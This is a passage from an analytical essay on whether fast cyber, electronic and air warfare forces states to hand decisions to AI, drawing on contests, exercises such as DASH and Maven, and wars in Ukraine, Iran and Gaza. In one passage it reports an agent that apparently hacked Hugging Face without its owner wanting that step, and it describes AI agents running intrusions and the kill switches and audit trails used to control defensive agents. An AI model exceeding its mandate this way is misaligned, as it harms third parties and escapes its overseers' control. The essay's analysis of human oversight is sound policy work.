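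These times matter only after somebody has noticed the intruder. In Mandiant's cases, the median time between a break-in and its discovery was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. Half an hour of human checking is about 0.15 percent of 14 days. A defender with that record would contain intrusions almost two weeks sooner by detecting them on the first day, but handing every approval to an AI system would make no meaningful difference.

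The median combines very different cases, since extortionists want their victims to know within days and spies hope never to be discovered. It still counts against the idea that defence is delayed mainly by waiting for human approval. AI may well help more with detection than with decisions. The Italian team warned that each action by an attacking agent can look like normal traffic, and that defenders have to judge from context, such as the origin, frequency and order of requests. Sifting through millions of such requests is a job for software, which is still a tool if it only flags suspicious patterns.

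### Writing a repair and installing it

DARPA's second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, tested whether AI systems could find and fix flaws in real software. Seven teams reached the final in August 2025. Their systems combined language models with older techniques such as fuzzing. They worked without human help on millions of lines of open-source code in which DARPA had planted flaws.

Between them, the seven systems in the final found 54 of 70 planted flaws (77 percent) and repaired 43 (61 percent), up from 37 and 25 percent in the semifinal a year earlier. They also found 18 real flaws that DARPA hadn't planted. A repair took 45 minutes on average, and a task cost about $152. No single system did as well as the seven combined, but the models available in late 2026 are much stronger than those of mid-2025, so the results are best read as a lower bound on what current systems can do.

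A repair that passes its tests on a contest server still has to reach thousands of machines that people are using. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* looked at serious flaws in equipment at the edge of company networks, such as firewalls and remote-access gateways. Owners fully fixed only about 54 percent of them within the year, and took a median of 32 days to do it. Makers had already supplied the patches, so the delay didn't come from writing them.

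By Amdahl's law, writing patches faster does little to speed up the whole process if installing them takes most of the time. Suppose writing a patch takes one day and installing it everywhere takes 32. An AI system that writes the patch instantly would make the whole process 1.03 times faster, while halving the installation time would make it 1.94 times faster.

Even an owner who installed every patch immediately would be exposed to some attacks. Mandiant estimates that in 2025 attackers began exploiting a flaw, on average, seven days before the patch came out. That average includes zero-days that attackers had used for weeks before anyone noticed. The Zero Day Clock's average of one day, mentioned earlier, isn't directly comparable because it counts from a flaw's disclosure rather than from its patch. By either measure, the old habit of patching once a month is far too slow for anything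 connected to the internet.

The Swiss advisory therefore asks organisations to install critical updates on internet-facing systems within 24 hours of release. That deadline leaves time for a person to approve each update, but it may not leave enough for the other steps involved.

An owner first has to know which machines run the affected software, and many organisations keep poor lists. Then somebody has to test the patch with the programs that depend on the software. A hospital can't restart its patient records system in the middle of the day, and a power company may have equipment that it can update only during planned maintenance. Some machines are so old that no patch exists. The UK NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed to AI that uncovers longstanding weaknesses. These delays don't come from approval gates, so an AI coordinator can't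 remove them by deciding faster.

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its security software, which its customers' computers installed automatically. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million Windows machines had crashed. No attacker was involved. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and technicians had to restore many of the computers by hand. Testing the update on a small group of machines first would have delayed it by some hours and prevented most of the damage.

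That incident involved no AI, and an AI system that tested its own repairs properly might have caught the fault. Better test environments and automatic roll-back would also shorten the wait. But these engineering improvements would speed up a defence whether or not a person makes the final decision.

The UK NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* goes further and argues that defenders can't use AI the way attackers can. Its author, Dave Chismon, cites the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. An attacker needs to know whether an exploit works, while a defender who wants to disconnect a payroll server at noon has to settle with the people who run payroll whether the danger justifies it. A machine could make that choice in a second, but it would be choosing between the interests of two departments, and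 someone would have to answer for the decision.

This is the strongest reason for thinking that defence will automate later than attack. It is also worrying, because the gap between attackers and defenders grows if attackers can remove their people and defenders can't. A defender under enough pressure might then let machines make the political decisions as well as the technical ones, because departments take too long to agree.

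Some remedies don't depend on reacting faster. Of the six measures in the Swiss advisory, only the patching deadline is mainly about speed, though the advice on detecting unusual behaviour is partly about it. The other four take effect before an attack starts: exposing fewer systems to the internet, requiring a second proof of identity at login, giving each account as few rights as possible and testing the network regularly. For example, an agent that makes a thousand guesses a second at a password gains little if login also requires a second proof of identity.

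### Letting agents act and people undo

Once an intruder is inside a network, a person or a program has to act within minutes. In the US Army's Project Griffin, AI agents take that action themselves. People keep control through an audit trail of what the agents did, an undo function, and a master kill switch that stops all the agents.

The audit trail doesn't slow anything down, but it only helps if someone reads it, and reading it has the same limits as reviewing. Undo reduces the harm from a mistaken response. If an agent locks out a colonel's account because the colonel has logged in from an unusual country, a technician can restore it in a minute. But this doesn't make up for the hour in which the colonel couldn't send an order, so undo works better for responses whose effects can be reversed.

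The kill switch is the least selective of the three. Using it during an attack stops a misbehaving agent but also slows the defence to human speed when speed is most needed. A commander who knows this may hesitate to use it. An enemy who knows it could try to make the agents look unreliable, for example by staging activity that provokes them into blocking legitimate users, so that the Army switches off its own defence.

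By the standard labels, Griffin puts people on the loop. It gives the agents authority over a class of actions, so it is evidence that fast conflict moves authority to machines. It isn't evidence for the claim about generality, because an agent can be very good at isolating computers and resetting passwords without being able to do anything else.

### Speed, intensity and control

So far the question has been how quickly each side can act. The first premise makes a larger claim, that tempo decides the contest, and the most direct challenge to it comes from a study of operations that were mostly slow. In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer asks why cyber operations between states have achieved less than strategists expected. Maschmeyer's answer is that they work by subversion. The attacker has to turn the victim's own systems against the victim without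 being discovered, and this forces a choice among three qualities:

- Speed is how quickly the attacker can prepare the operation and produce its effect.
- Intensity is how much harm or change the effect amounts to.
- Control is how far the attacker can determine what happens in the victim's systems, and avoid effects that nobody intended.

Improving an attack's speed, damage or control tends to make at least one of the others worse. An attacker who hurries has less time to learn how the target works, so the attack is more likely to fail, be noticed or do something unexpected. A more damaging attack usually has to reach better-protected equipment, which takes longer and gives defenders more chances to discover it. Keeping control also takes time, because the attacker has to study the target patiently.

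Maschmeyer tested the idea on Russian operations against Ukraine. The attack on Ukraine's power grid in December 2015 took many months to prepare but cut off electricity for only a few hours. NotPetya, malicious software that was delivered through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program in 2017, did far more damage, but it also spread around the world and hit Russian companies. The table lists these two attacks with the more recent cases.

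| Operation | Speed | Intensity | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian power grid, 2015 | Many months of preparation | About 225,000 customers without power, for up to six hours | High during the attack, with operators switching equipment off remotely |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Spread worldwide within hours | More than $10 billion in damage | Lost once it spread beyond Ukraine |
| GTG-1002, 2025 | Hours for each stage | Data theft from a handful of targets | People approved the main steps and checked findings |
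| Credential theft, 2026 | Under six hours | Thousands of stolen credentials | Agents followed playbooks and fixed errors themselves |
| exploit_agent, 2026 | Attacks soon after a patch, with no human delay | Stolen data, number of victims unknown | Many traces left behind |
| Swiss cases, 2026 | A fraction of the time a person would need | Four break-ins, no major outages | Unknown |

The recent cases mostly fit the trilemma. They are fast, and their known effects are mild compared with those of the power cut or NotPetya. The best fit is exploit_agent, whose builders appear to have given up stealth for speed. GTG-1002 also fits, but its operators gave up some speed to keep control. None of the four combined great speed with severe and precisely aimed damage, as a case would have to do to break the trilemma.

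That evidence is weaker than it looks. Thieves and spies don't usually want to cause a blackout, so we can infer little from the lack of one about whether they could have caused it. In the Swiss cases, nobody knows what the attackers wanted. The sample is also skewed, because investigators catch noisy operations more easily than quiet ones. A fast, well-controlled and completely silent intrusion wouldn't appear in the table.

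AI could also change the outcome without abolishing the trade-off. The trilemma holds that an attacker with given means must give up some of one quality to get more of another, but better means can improve all three at once. In Maschmeyer's account, much of the delay comes from learning how an unfamiliar system works, which Claude did quickly for GTG-1002. In one successful intrusion, it mapped the victim's entire network and picked out the most valuable systems by itself. If agents could learn an electricity company's control system in a day, an attacker might manage in a week what took many months in 2015. The attacker would still have to choose between going faster and being more careful, but even a careful attack would be quick.

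Networks of office computers are much easier to learn than power stations, whose equipment varies from site to site and often has little public documentation. The UK NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years. Break-ins like the Swiss ones would not prove that AI can carry out such attacks without people. That would take an agent causing a large blackout in one chosen region, after a few days' preparation and with no spillover.

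Attackers who hand the work to agents can also lose control in a way that Maschmeyer's cases didn't involve. NotPetya's developers lost control of a program that did what they had written, whereas an agent can choose a step that its owner never wanted. Otto mentions one such incident from the summer of 2026, in which an OpenAI agent hacked the software development platform Hugging Face, apparently without aiming at specific targets. A criminal might not care about that risk. But if a government's agent moved from a rival's ministry into the rival's hospitals, it could start a war that the government hadn't chosen. The government therefore has a reason to keep a person at the gates, even when that slows the attack.

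Speed therefore decides only some cyber contests. It matters most in the hours after a patch comes out, when attackers are looking for anyone who hasn't installed it, and in the minutes after an intruder gets in. It matters much less to a state that wants to steal a particular secret or cause a particular power cut, because it can choose when to act and spend months preparing. GTG-1002's few minutes of human review made little difference to an attacker of this kind.

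## Electronic warfare: automatic reaction by narrow systems

Electronic warfare, the contest over radio and radar signals, was also on Work's list of fights to leave to machines. A radar sends out pulses and measures their echoes. *Cognitive RF Systems* (Haigh, 2026) describes how radar jammers confuse these echoes, while radio jammers drown out transmissions between radios. Forces also listen for enemy signals and protect their own, for example by hopping rapidly between frequencies.

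Suppose a missile battery's radar starts tracking an aircraft. The aircraft's defence has five steps.

1. Receive the signal. An antenna picks up pulses that may last only microseconds, and a receiver turns them into numbers.
2. Identify it. Software compares the frequency, length and rhythm of the pulses with those of known radars.
3. Choose a countermeasure, such as noise or a false echo. Haigh puts the time for both observing and deciding at milliseconds or less.
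4. Transmit. To make a false echo, the jammer stores the radar's own pulse, alters it and sends it back. RF Essentials, a trade website, puts the processing delay at 50 to 200 nanoseconds (billionths of a second).
5. Judge the effect. The system compares what the radar does next with what it should do if the jamming worked. This can't happen faster than the radar reacts, so it may take anything from milliseconds to seconds.

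The delay in the fourth step matters because a radar calculates distance from the time an echo takes to return. A delay of 100 nanoseconds makes the aircraft seem 15 metres further away. If a person needed a fifth of a second to send the pulse back, the false echo would appear to come from 30,000 kilometres away.

This cycle is too fast to include human approval, so people decide in advance which signals count as threats, how the system should respond to each, and when to switch it on. Air forces were doing this long before machine learning.

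### A library or a system that learns

The usual design relies on a threat library, a file that describes known radars and jammers and can also contain the response to each. In flight, the computer looks up the signal and reacts. Specialists update the file between missions. This fixed library worked well for decades because radars changed slowly.

A modern software-controlled radar can produce signals nobody has recorded and switch between them in flight. In *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum*, a RAND study for the US Air Force, Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues (2023) concluded that against the most adaptable radars an update would have to arrive within minutes at most. They also asked specialists how long each step of an update took.

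| Step | Best case | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Record the new signal | 24 hours | Days to months |
| Process the recording | A few seconds | A few seconds |
| Analyse it | Immediate, or 1 hour | 1–4 days |
| Store and share the result | Minutes | 4 hours |
| Assemble the intelligence on the radar | Days | 1 month |
| Write the library update | Within 1 week | 6 months |
| Test it | 9 months (F-16) | 6 months (F-35), 12 months (F-16) |
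| Load it onto aircraft | 48 hours | 72 hours |

These estimates date from about 2021, and urgent updates can skip some of the early steps. Even so, specialists said an urgent library change for one known threat took weeks or months.

Excluding the recording, the average times for an F-35 update add up to about 13 months. If software wrote the update instantly, the total would still be about seven months. Vedula and colleagues argue that speeding up one step of the process lengthens the queue at another, and that automating every step that can be automated still wouldn't bring the total down to minutes. Much of the delay comes from gathering intelligence and from testing, and handing the approvals to an AI system would not remove that part.

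Their long-term answer is to let the aircraft learn during the flight. The field calls this cognitive electronic warfare, to distinguish it from adaptive systems, which adjust to conditions but don't retrain themselves in use. In one method Haigh describes, engineers train a large neural network before the mission and freeze almost all of it, and the aircraft retrains only the last layer as new signals arrive. The large network can't learn from a single example in flight, and a rare radar mode may be lethal before the aircraft has met it several times. In Shephard Media's *Fast decisions from cognitive electronic warfare technology may be crucial*, Haigh warns that an unfamiliar transmitter can kill in under a minute.

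This takes a decision away from specialists on the ground, but the system's task is still to recognise and counter signals. Retraining the last layer doesn't enable it to do anything else.

Learning in flight also creates problems that a library doesn't have. Two aircraft that have received different signals might classify the same radar differently, one as a threat and the other as harmless. During trials, the software may learn the quirks of the test equipment instead of those of enemy radars. Since the system changes after delivery, testers have to check how it learns as well as what it has learned so far. Vedula and colleagues expect the demand for human analysts to grow, because people must collect and label the training data.

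### From DARPA's programmes to current tests

DARPA, which ran the two cyber contests, was already testing this approach a decade ago. Its Adaptive Radar Countermeasures programme (ARC) was meant to let aircraft pick out an unknown radar among other signals, work out what threat it posed and generate a countermeasure on the spot. A sister programme, Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare (BLADE), had the same aim for radio communications, where it was meant to replace countermeasures that staff developed by hand in a laboratory.

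Both programmes produced working demonstrations. RF Globalnet's *Lockheed Martin Demonstrates Adaptive Communications Jamming* (2016) reports flight tests in which BLADE countered new radio threats in "minutes, not months". Mönch's *DARPA’s Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC) project* reports BAE Systems' statement that its ARC system had countered advanced threats in a closed-loop test, in which the simulated radar could react to the jamming. BAE Systems' *DARPA extends cognitive electronic warfare development contract* (2016) announced that DARPA had given the company another $13.3 million in November 2016 to continue. These are contractors' descriptions of their own products, and they don't include success rates.

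Recent public evidence is not much better. In February 2026, BAE Systems and the US Air Force flew a jamming pod designed for large drones, according to Bolt Flight's *BAE Systems Flight-Tests Scalable Electromagnetic Attack Pod*. The flight tested a way of spreading jammers over many aircraft, so it provides little evidence of how well a jammer can learn. Militaries keep their best jammers secret, so better systems may well be in service.

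*Learning an Opponent-aware Anti-jamming Strategy via Online Convex Optimization* (2026) states that many learning methods for choosing radar frequencies need too much data and computing power to work in real time. *A Unified Anti-Jamming Design in Complex Environments Based on Cross-Modal Fusion* (2025) trains a network to choose the radar's next signal using a score of how well the last one performed. Both papers describe narrow controllers, and the first addresses slowness with a more specialised method.

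Electronic warfare equipment sometimes doesn't need machine learning. DARPA's Squad X programme developed equipment for small infantry units, including devices that detect and jam enemy signals. AFCEA's *AI and Attack Radios Teach DARPA Unexpected Lessons* reports that these devices could make smart decisions without AI. AI was more useful for planning ahead than for deciding faster.

Nightly updates are a middle option between yearly updates and learning in flight. During a two-week test of Angry Kitten, a US jamming pod, engineers rewrote its threat file every night to improve its performance against the next day's threats, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *New combat pod system wakes up with software updates during test*. The pod reacted at machine speed but relied on people to adapt it. Nightly updates would be too slow against a radar that changes during a single flight,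 but they are hundreds of times faster than the average F-35 update.

### The slower contest in Ukraine

In Ukraine, both sides rely on small drones that a pilot steers by radio while watching live video, and both sides jam them. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* describes Ukrainian control links that detect jamming and switch channels automatically. But they can only switch to frequencies that the drone's radio supports. Once the enemy can jam all of those, somebody has to build a different radio.

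Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, an Australian Army study based on 38 interviews, reports that small drones mainly used two bands in 2023, at 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025 their frequencies ranged from 300–400 megahertz up to 1,200. Jamming the whole range takes many more jammers, and coverage along the front still has gaps.

David Axe, writing for the think tank CEPA, cites an analyst's estimate that each side introduces new drones or new defences every two weeks to three months. One of Molloy's interviewees describes weekly changes, while major modifications to long-range drones take four to six weeks.

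Those figures measure how often something new appears, not how long the old thing keeps working. A frequency change may lose its value within weeks, but fibre-optic drones have lasted much longer. The pilot steers them through a thin cable that trails behind the drone, so there is no radio link to jam. A Ukrainian specialist first documented Russian ones on 7 March 2024, and Ukraine had copied them a week later. More than two years on, jamming still doesn't work against them, and their reported range has grown from 15–25 kilometres in January 2026 to 40–50. However, the cable is heavy and catches on trees, and soldiers now try to shoot the drones down with shotguns.

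People from many different groups make these changes. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* quotes a description of soldiers, start-ups, volunteers and government agencies working as a single system that can get a prototype to the front in weeks. The correspondent David Kirichenko, whom Axe quotes, thinks close contact between developers and front-line soldiers is key.

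A general AI model could speed up this work, particularly the software. If one side could redesign its control links in two days and the other needed two weeks, the slower side would be under pressure to use such a model too. But a person has time to check a design that took two days. Factories also limit the pace. One of Molloy's interviewees said that Ukraine had to build up its fibre production from nothing in 2024 and 2025.

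### Too slow, or cut off?

Drones in Ukraine are also becoming more autonomous. Ukrainska Pravda's *A shield against FPV drones* (2025) describes some that can find a target automatically after losing contact with the pilot. Engineers add this autonomy mainly so that a drone can finish its attack after jamming cuts the video link, not because people are too slow. A pilot with a working link can steer a drone into a moving vehicle.

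Fibre-optic drones provide a good test of whether the main problem is the lost link or slow human reactions. The cable restores the link but does not make the pilot faster. If slow reactions were the main problem, the cable would hardly help, yet both sides have spent heavily to fly these drones with human pilots.

Interceptor drones, which ram or shoot down other drones, are a similar case. In March 2026 remotely operated Ukrainian interceptors destroyed several Shaheds, the long-range attack drones that Russia launches at cities. A month later, Ukraine's defence minister said that pilots could work from hundreds or thousands of kilometres away. An interviewee who uses interceptors told Molloy that every manufacturer was working towards full autonomy but none had achieved it. Speed may matter more in intercepting drones than in attacking vehicles.

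A link can also fail without jamming. SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine from its Starlink satellite service on 1 February 2026. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*, this made it harder for Russia to hit Ukrainian supply lines at long range. Russian forces looked for other ways to connect, including mesh networks, in which drones can relay signals to each other.

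A military that is too slow has to automate, prepare its choices earlier or slow the enemy down. A military that keeps losing its links has more options, such as a cable, a relay, another frequency or a drone that can fly the last stretch on its own to a target a person has already picked. None of these options needs a general agent. But nobody can call the drone off after the link is lost, and it can also fly that last stretch on its own when the link is working.

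Wise expected machines that lose contact to coordinate among themselves, but jamming would also cut them off from an AI coordinator in a distant data centre. The system making the choices would then have to run on board. Haigh points out that power and computing capacity are limited there, and that connections to other machines may be missing. This favours small, specialised controllers, at least until much more capable models fit on a drone.

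### Joining jammers, radios and drones

The most basic coordination problem in electronic warfare is to avoid jamming your own side. Vedula and colleagues cite a report that jammers have sometimes blocked radios on the same aircraft. Planners can prevent much of this by listing frequencies that nobody may jam, or by giving jammers and radios different time slots.

Plans like these fail when the enemy or a friendly unit does something unexpected, so engineers have added automatic adjustments. DARPA (2021) describes a programme to develop tunable filters that protect a radio from interference, including interference from its own side. The U.S. Army's *Army fast-tracks adaptable radars for congested environments* describes software that learns how interference behaves, finds a clear part of the spectrum and fits the radar's signal into it.

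Such controllers have a clear measure of success in how well the signal gets through. Sharing spectrum across a whole force is harder, because somebody has to decide whether the artillery's radio matters more than the medics'. By Haigh's count, a single transceiver can have more than a thousand adjustable settings, so no person could set everything by hand. A commander could still rank the users before the battle and let software work out the settings.

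In 2022, separate groups of Ukrainian operators each jammed their own targets. StrategyPage's *Ukrainian Electronic Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a newer system that combines detecting, identifying and suppressing targets, and intercepts a drone's video feed to help confirm what it has found. Combining these tasks makes the cycle quicker, but they are all still part of electronic warfare.

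The fourth premise, that coordination against an adaptive opponent needs general judgement, is about joining different tasks. In the most relevant public test, in July 2026, L3Harris (2026) and the drone software company Shield AI connected two existing products, one that manages information about the radio spectrum and one that flies aircraft. Without human intervention, drones detected and analysed an unknown threat, the first system shared the data, and the second rerouted later drones through a safe area.

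So two specialised systems can coordinate across tasks without a general agent above them. The evidence is limited because it comes from a company announcement that omits reaction times, the number of trials and how often the route was wrong. The engineers had also chosen the rule connecting the two systems in advance: if there is a threat, fly around it.

Real commanders have more options than that. A Ukrainian drone operator told Molloy that units often send one drone to destroy the jammer and then send in the rest. A commander might also jam the enemy's radar, wait, or use a cyber operation against the network behind it. Choosing among these options means weighing lost drones, lost surprise and the risk of escalation, which a controller built to improve a radio signal can't do. But a cyber operation against military equipment usually takes long preparation, so planners can coordinate it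 with the jamming hours or days before the attack and leave a script to trigger both.

The first half of the fourth premise therefore looks right: a library that never changes during a flight will lose to a radar that does. The second half doesn't follow, because narrow systems can do the adapting in electronic warfare.

Defenders needed general judgement when the opponent stopped using radio and began controlling drones by cable, which no jammer could have stopped, however quickly it learned. Soldiers had to think of using shotguns, and they had weeks to do so. The premise would be much stronger if opponents could make such unexpected changes every few seconds. One Russian tactic comes a little closer. A fixed-wing drone carries a smaller one and releases it after landing or being jammed, so defenders who jam the first drone have minutes or less to deal with the second. A system with fixed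 rules would be unprepared the first time, but defenders can add a rule once they know the tactic.

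## Battle planning and targeting: human approval under time pressure

In an air campaign, battle management staff help decide whether to jam a radar, bomb it or fly around it. They match sensors, aircraft and weapons to targets while the fighting goes on. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), US Air Force battle manager Steven Mohan gives the example of a single request that may need a weapon on one aircraft, another weapon on a second, an intelligence aircraft in support, and a data link. The staff also consider the weather, the risk to civilians and which forces are free. They then produce a course of action, a military plan for which units do what, when and with which weapons.

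The argument that speed forces states to let AI coordinate their tools fits battle planning and targeting better than most of cyber or electronic warfare. Battle managers take results from many separate tools, decide what should happen next, and weigh very different things, such as a pilot's safety against the value of surprise. If speed ever forces states to hand general judgement to a machine, it will probably be for this work.

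### Aegis and Patriot

Air and missile defence crews have supervised systems that automate a small part of this work since the 1980s. In the best-known disaster involving Aegis, the ship's system that Work cited as a precedent, people made the decision to fire. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after first seeing the aircraft as a possible threat. Aegis recorded the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship, as an attacking fighter might. US Navy investigators thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had distorted how the crew read the data.

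On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The battery's software had classified the jet as a missile homing in on its radar, and its operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) recounts that an officer had ordered the launchers to "ready" without intending to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

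In a 2005 review, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot ran largely automatically and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. This approach makes sense against a heavy missile raid, but in Iraq the batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly flights in view, even a very low misclassification rate was likely to kill someone eventually. The board recommended giving operators more control.

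### What the DASH experiments measured

In 2025 the US Air Force began testing whether software could do the broader planning work. The Air Force's model of command breaks the process into 52 choices, and each Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiment covered one part of that model. Software teams had two weeks to write a tool. According to ExecutiveGov, battle managers first worked through a combat scenario with their existing tools, then a similar one with the new software.

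The planning times used earlier come from DASH-2, a July 2025 experiment in which staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and software produced ten in about eight seconds. Six companies and one Air Force team built the tools, which were meant to choose the best available weapon for a target. Breaking Defense calculated that the software was 400 times faster, but that figure compares plans per second, and a commander needs one good plan. The wait for a set of plans fell by a factor of 120. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the experiments, gave DefenseScoop a much lower figure of sixteen times faster. The measured speed gain therefore depends heavily on what is being compared.

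Some of the software's plans wouldn't have worked because of subtle errors, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. But the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software was about as accurate as people, and that one change to one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent.

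The number of plans may matter more than the speed. Two companies' tools each produced over 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At 70 percent validity, 1,800 of every 6,000 would be faulty. Nobody can read a hundred plans a minute, so the software ranked them by the commander's intent and the changing situation. A battle manager who reads the top three for each problem sees only 1 percent of the options, so the ranking largely determines the choice.

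DASH-3, held in September 2025, used harder problems. American, Canadian and British personnel had to plan airstrikes, reroute aircraft from a damaged base and protect a disabled, drifting ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people typically took around 19 minutes to write courses of action, and 48 percent of these were viable. The software took under a minute, and 97 percent of the best system's plans were viable.

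Those percentages compare the best of several machines with typical human performance. The Air Force hasn't published the software's average score or the best human crew's score, so the gap between a typical machine and a typical person could be much smaller. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* lists other reasons for caution. The winning company had reformatted all the data and rewritten the narrative parts of the briefing for its software. The people worked outside their usual training, on unfamiliar unclassified systems and under deliberate stress, and one had only two years' training. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

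Writing courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in producing an executable plan. If all 13 took equally long, doing this one instantly would make the whole process 1.08 times faster. The steps surely differ in length, but making one of them twenty times faster won't speed up the whole process by that much.

Even with these caveats, 97 percent against 48 is a large gap, and AI models have improved a lot since. The gap also creates a problem for human approval that has little to do with speed, because a person who gets half of their own plans wrong in an unfamiliar kind of operation may be a poor judge of a machine's plan for the same operation. One battle manager at DASH-2 told DefenseScoop that they lacked the training to make full use of the other services' equipment. Checking a plan is often easier than writing one, but the published results don't include how many faulty plans the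 participants caught.

The next step was to connect several tools. In May 2026 the Air Force ran an experiment called MASH, in which three tools from different companies identified possible threats, matched weapons to them and wrote courses of action. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* (2026) reports that an "orchestrator" written by the Air Force Research Laboratory let the tools exchange data in a form each could use. One battle manager said a team could now finish five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one used to take.

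This is the closest public test of the claim that fast planning needs an AI coordinator. The coordinator mostly translated results and passed them from tool to tool, while people made the final choice and took roughly ten minutes per task. The Air Force used the coordinator again in July, in an exercise where the rules of engagement changed partway through. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley quotes Ohlund as saying that the experiments are moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Those problems will test the need for general judgement much better, but the article gives no performance figures. The Pentagon's Agent Network project aims to use AI agents more widely in the same work.

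Operators may also find it easier to catch errors in narrow tools than in a general coordinator. Major General Luke Cropsey, who oversaw the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, argued in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that operators can still sense what the result of a restricted task should look like. They can therefore notice when the AI gets it wrong. That becomes harder as one system takes over more of the steps.

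### Maven in the war with Iran

Project Maven, which began in 2017 by finding targets in drone footage, has grown into a system that US forces use to run a war. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains how the current version works. Software marks possible targets on live imagery, and a user selects one. The system then compares the weapons that could strike it, based on time, distance and fuel. The user orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result.

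Much of the gain comes from software carrying information that staff used to move by hand between eight or nine systems. Drew Cukor, Maven's founding director, estimated that people had spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. If that is right, software that gathered all the data instantly would make the work 33 times faster, with people still doing all the analysis. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps using Maven needed about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000.

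But Maven also does some of the choosing. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how Maven identifies the unit best placed to strike a target and generates a course of action for that unit. Since late 2024, Maven has included Anthropic's Claude, a general language model. The combined system can rank targets by importance, review damage reports after an attack and produce a new target list within minutes. These tasks make up most of a decision cycle, although an officer is supposed to review every target before anyone orders a strike.

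Maven's place in the US military now looks secure. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary ordered that it become a programme of record, which gives it stable funding. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every combatant command was already using it. By September it was spreading to logistics, force readiness and budgets, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026).

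The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, was Maven's largest test. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day and more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. According to CSIS, the first day's total was ten times what was possible before Maven, though the number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are available. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that AI had cut work that took hours or days to seconds, but that people would always decide what to shoot and when (quoted in DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026)).

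The number of strikes alone didn't make careful review impossible. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, so 20 people on duty around the clock could have spent 29 minutes on each target if each needed only one reviewer. At the average rate over the 38 days, they could have spent 84 minutes. But the Pentagon hasn't said how many people reviewed targets, and a proper review needs several specialists, so they may have had much less time for each one.

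Careful review also mattered because Maven often misidentified objects. According to Pentagon figures published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. Those figures are old by AI standards, and the current system is probably better.

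### How a bottleneck turns into improvisation

Two professors at the US Army War College, Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras, argue that keeping a person in this loop will fail in a high-intensity war. Their essay, *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, quotes Israeli officers whose accounts appeared in April 2024, and it most likely came out later that year. Hill and Gerras lay out a sequence. Sensors and autonomous weapons create more decisions, and more complicated ones, than people can handle. A bottleneck forms. The people at the bottleneck can't slow the flow, can't get help because everyone else is overloaded too, and won't give up because military culture forbids it. So they improvise, in ways such as these:

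- Bundling means approving a batch of recommendations as one decision, without knowing much about what is in it.
- Excessive deference means accepting what the machine recommends without the checks that procedure requires.
- Changing settings without permission means, for example, lowering the priority of some decisions or letting the AI handle more of them by itself.

Each of these clears the backlog of decisions awaiting approval while leaving a person formally in charge. Hill and Gerras conclude that requiring human approval may produce worse decisions than an openly autonomous system would, and that lethal decisions made by machines alone are probably inevitable.

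The mechanism is plausible. It also means an overloaded review can seem to be working well to someone reading the log, which would show short waits but not the drop in quality.

### Twenty seconds per target

The best-known evidence comes from Gaza. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation of an Israeli system called Lavender in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that early in the war the army approved using its lists without thoroughly checking each name. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target. Reviewers mostly just checked that the person was a man. The army had reportedly checked a sample and found that Lavender was wrong about 10 percent of the time, which would mean about 3,700 people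 if the rate held across the list.

The Israeli military disputed this account. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. But if the officers' account is accurate, it includes all three of Hill and Gerras's improvisations. The general approval of the lists was a form of bundling, and the 20-second reviews were deference. One officer described adding around 1,200 people to a tracking system on their own initiative, which resembles changing the settings.

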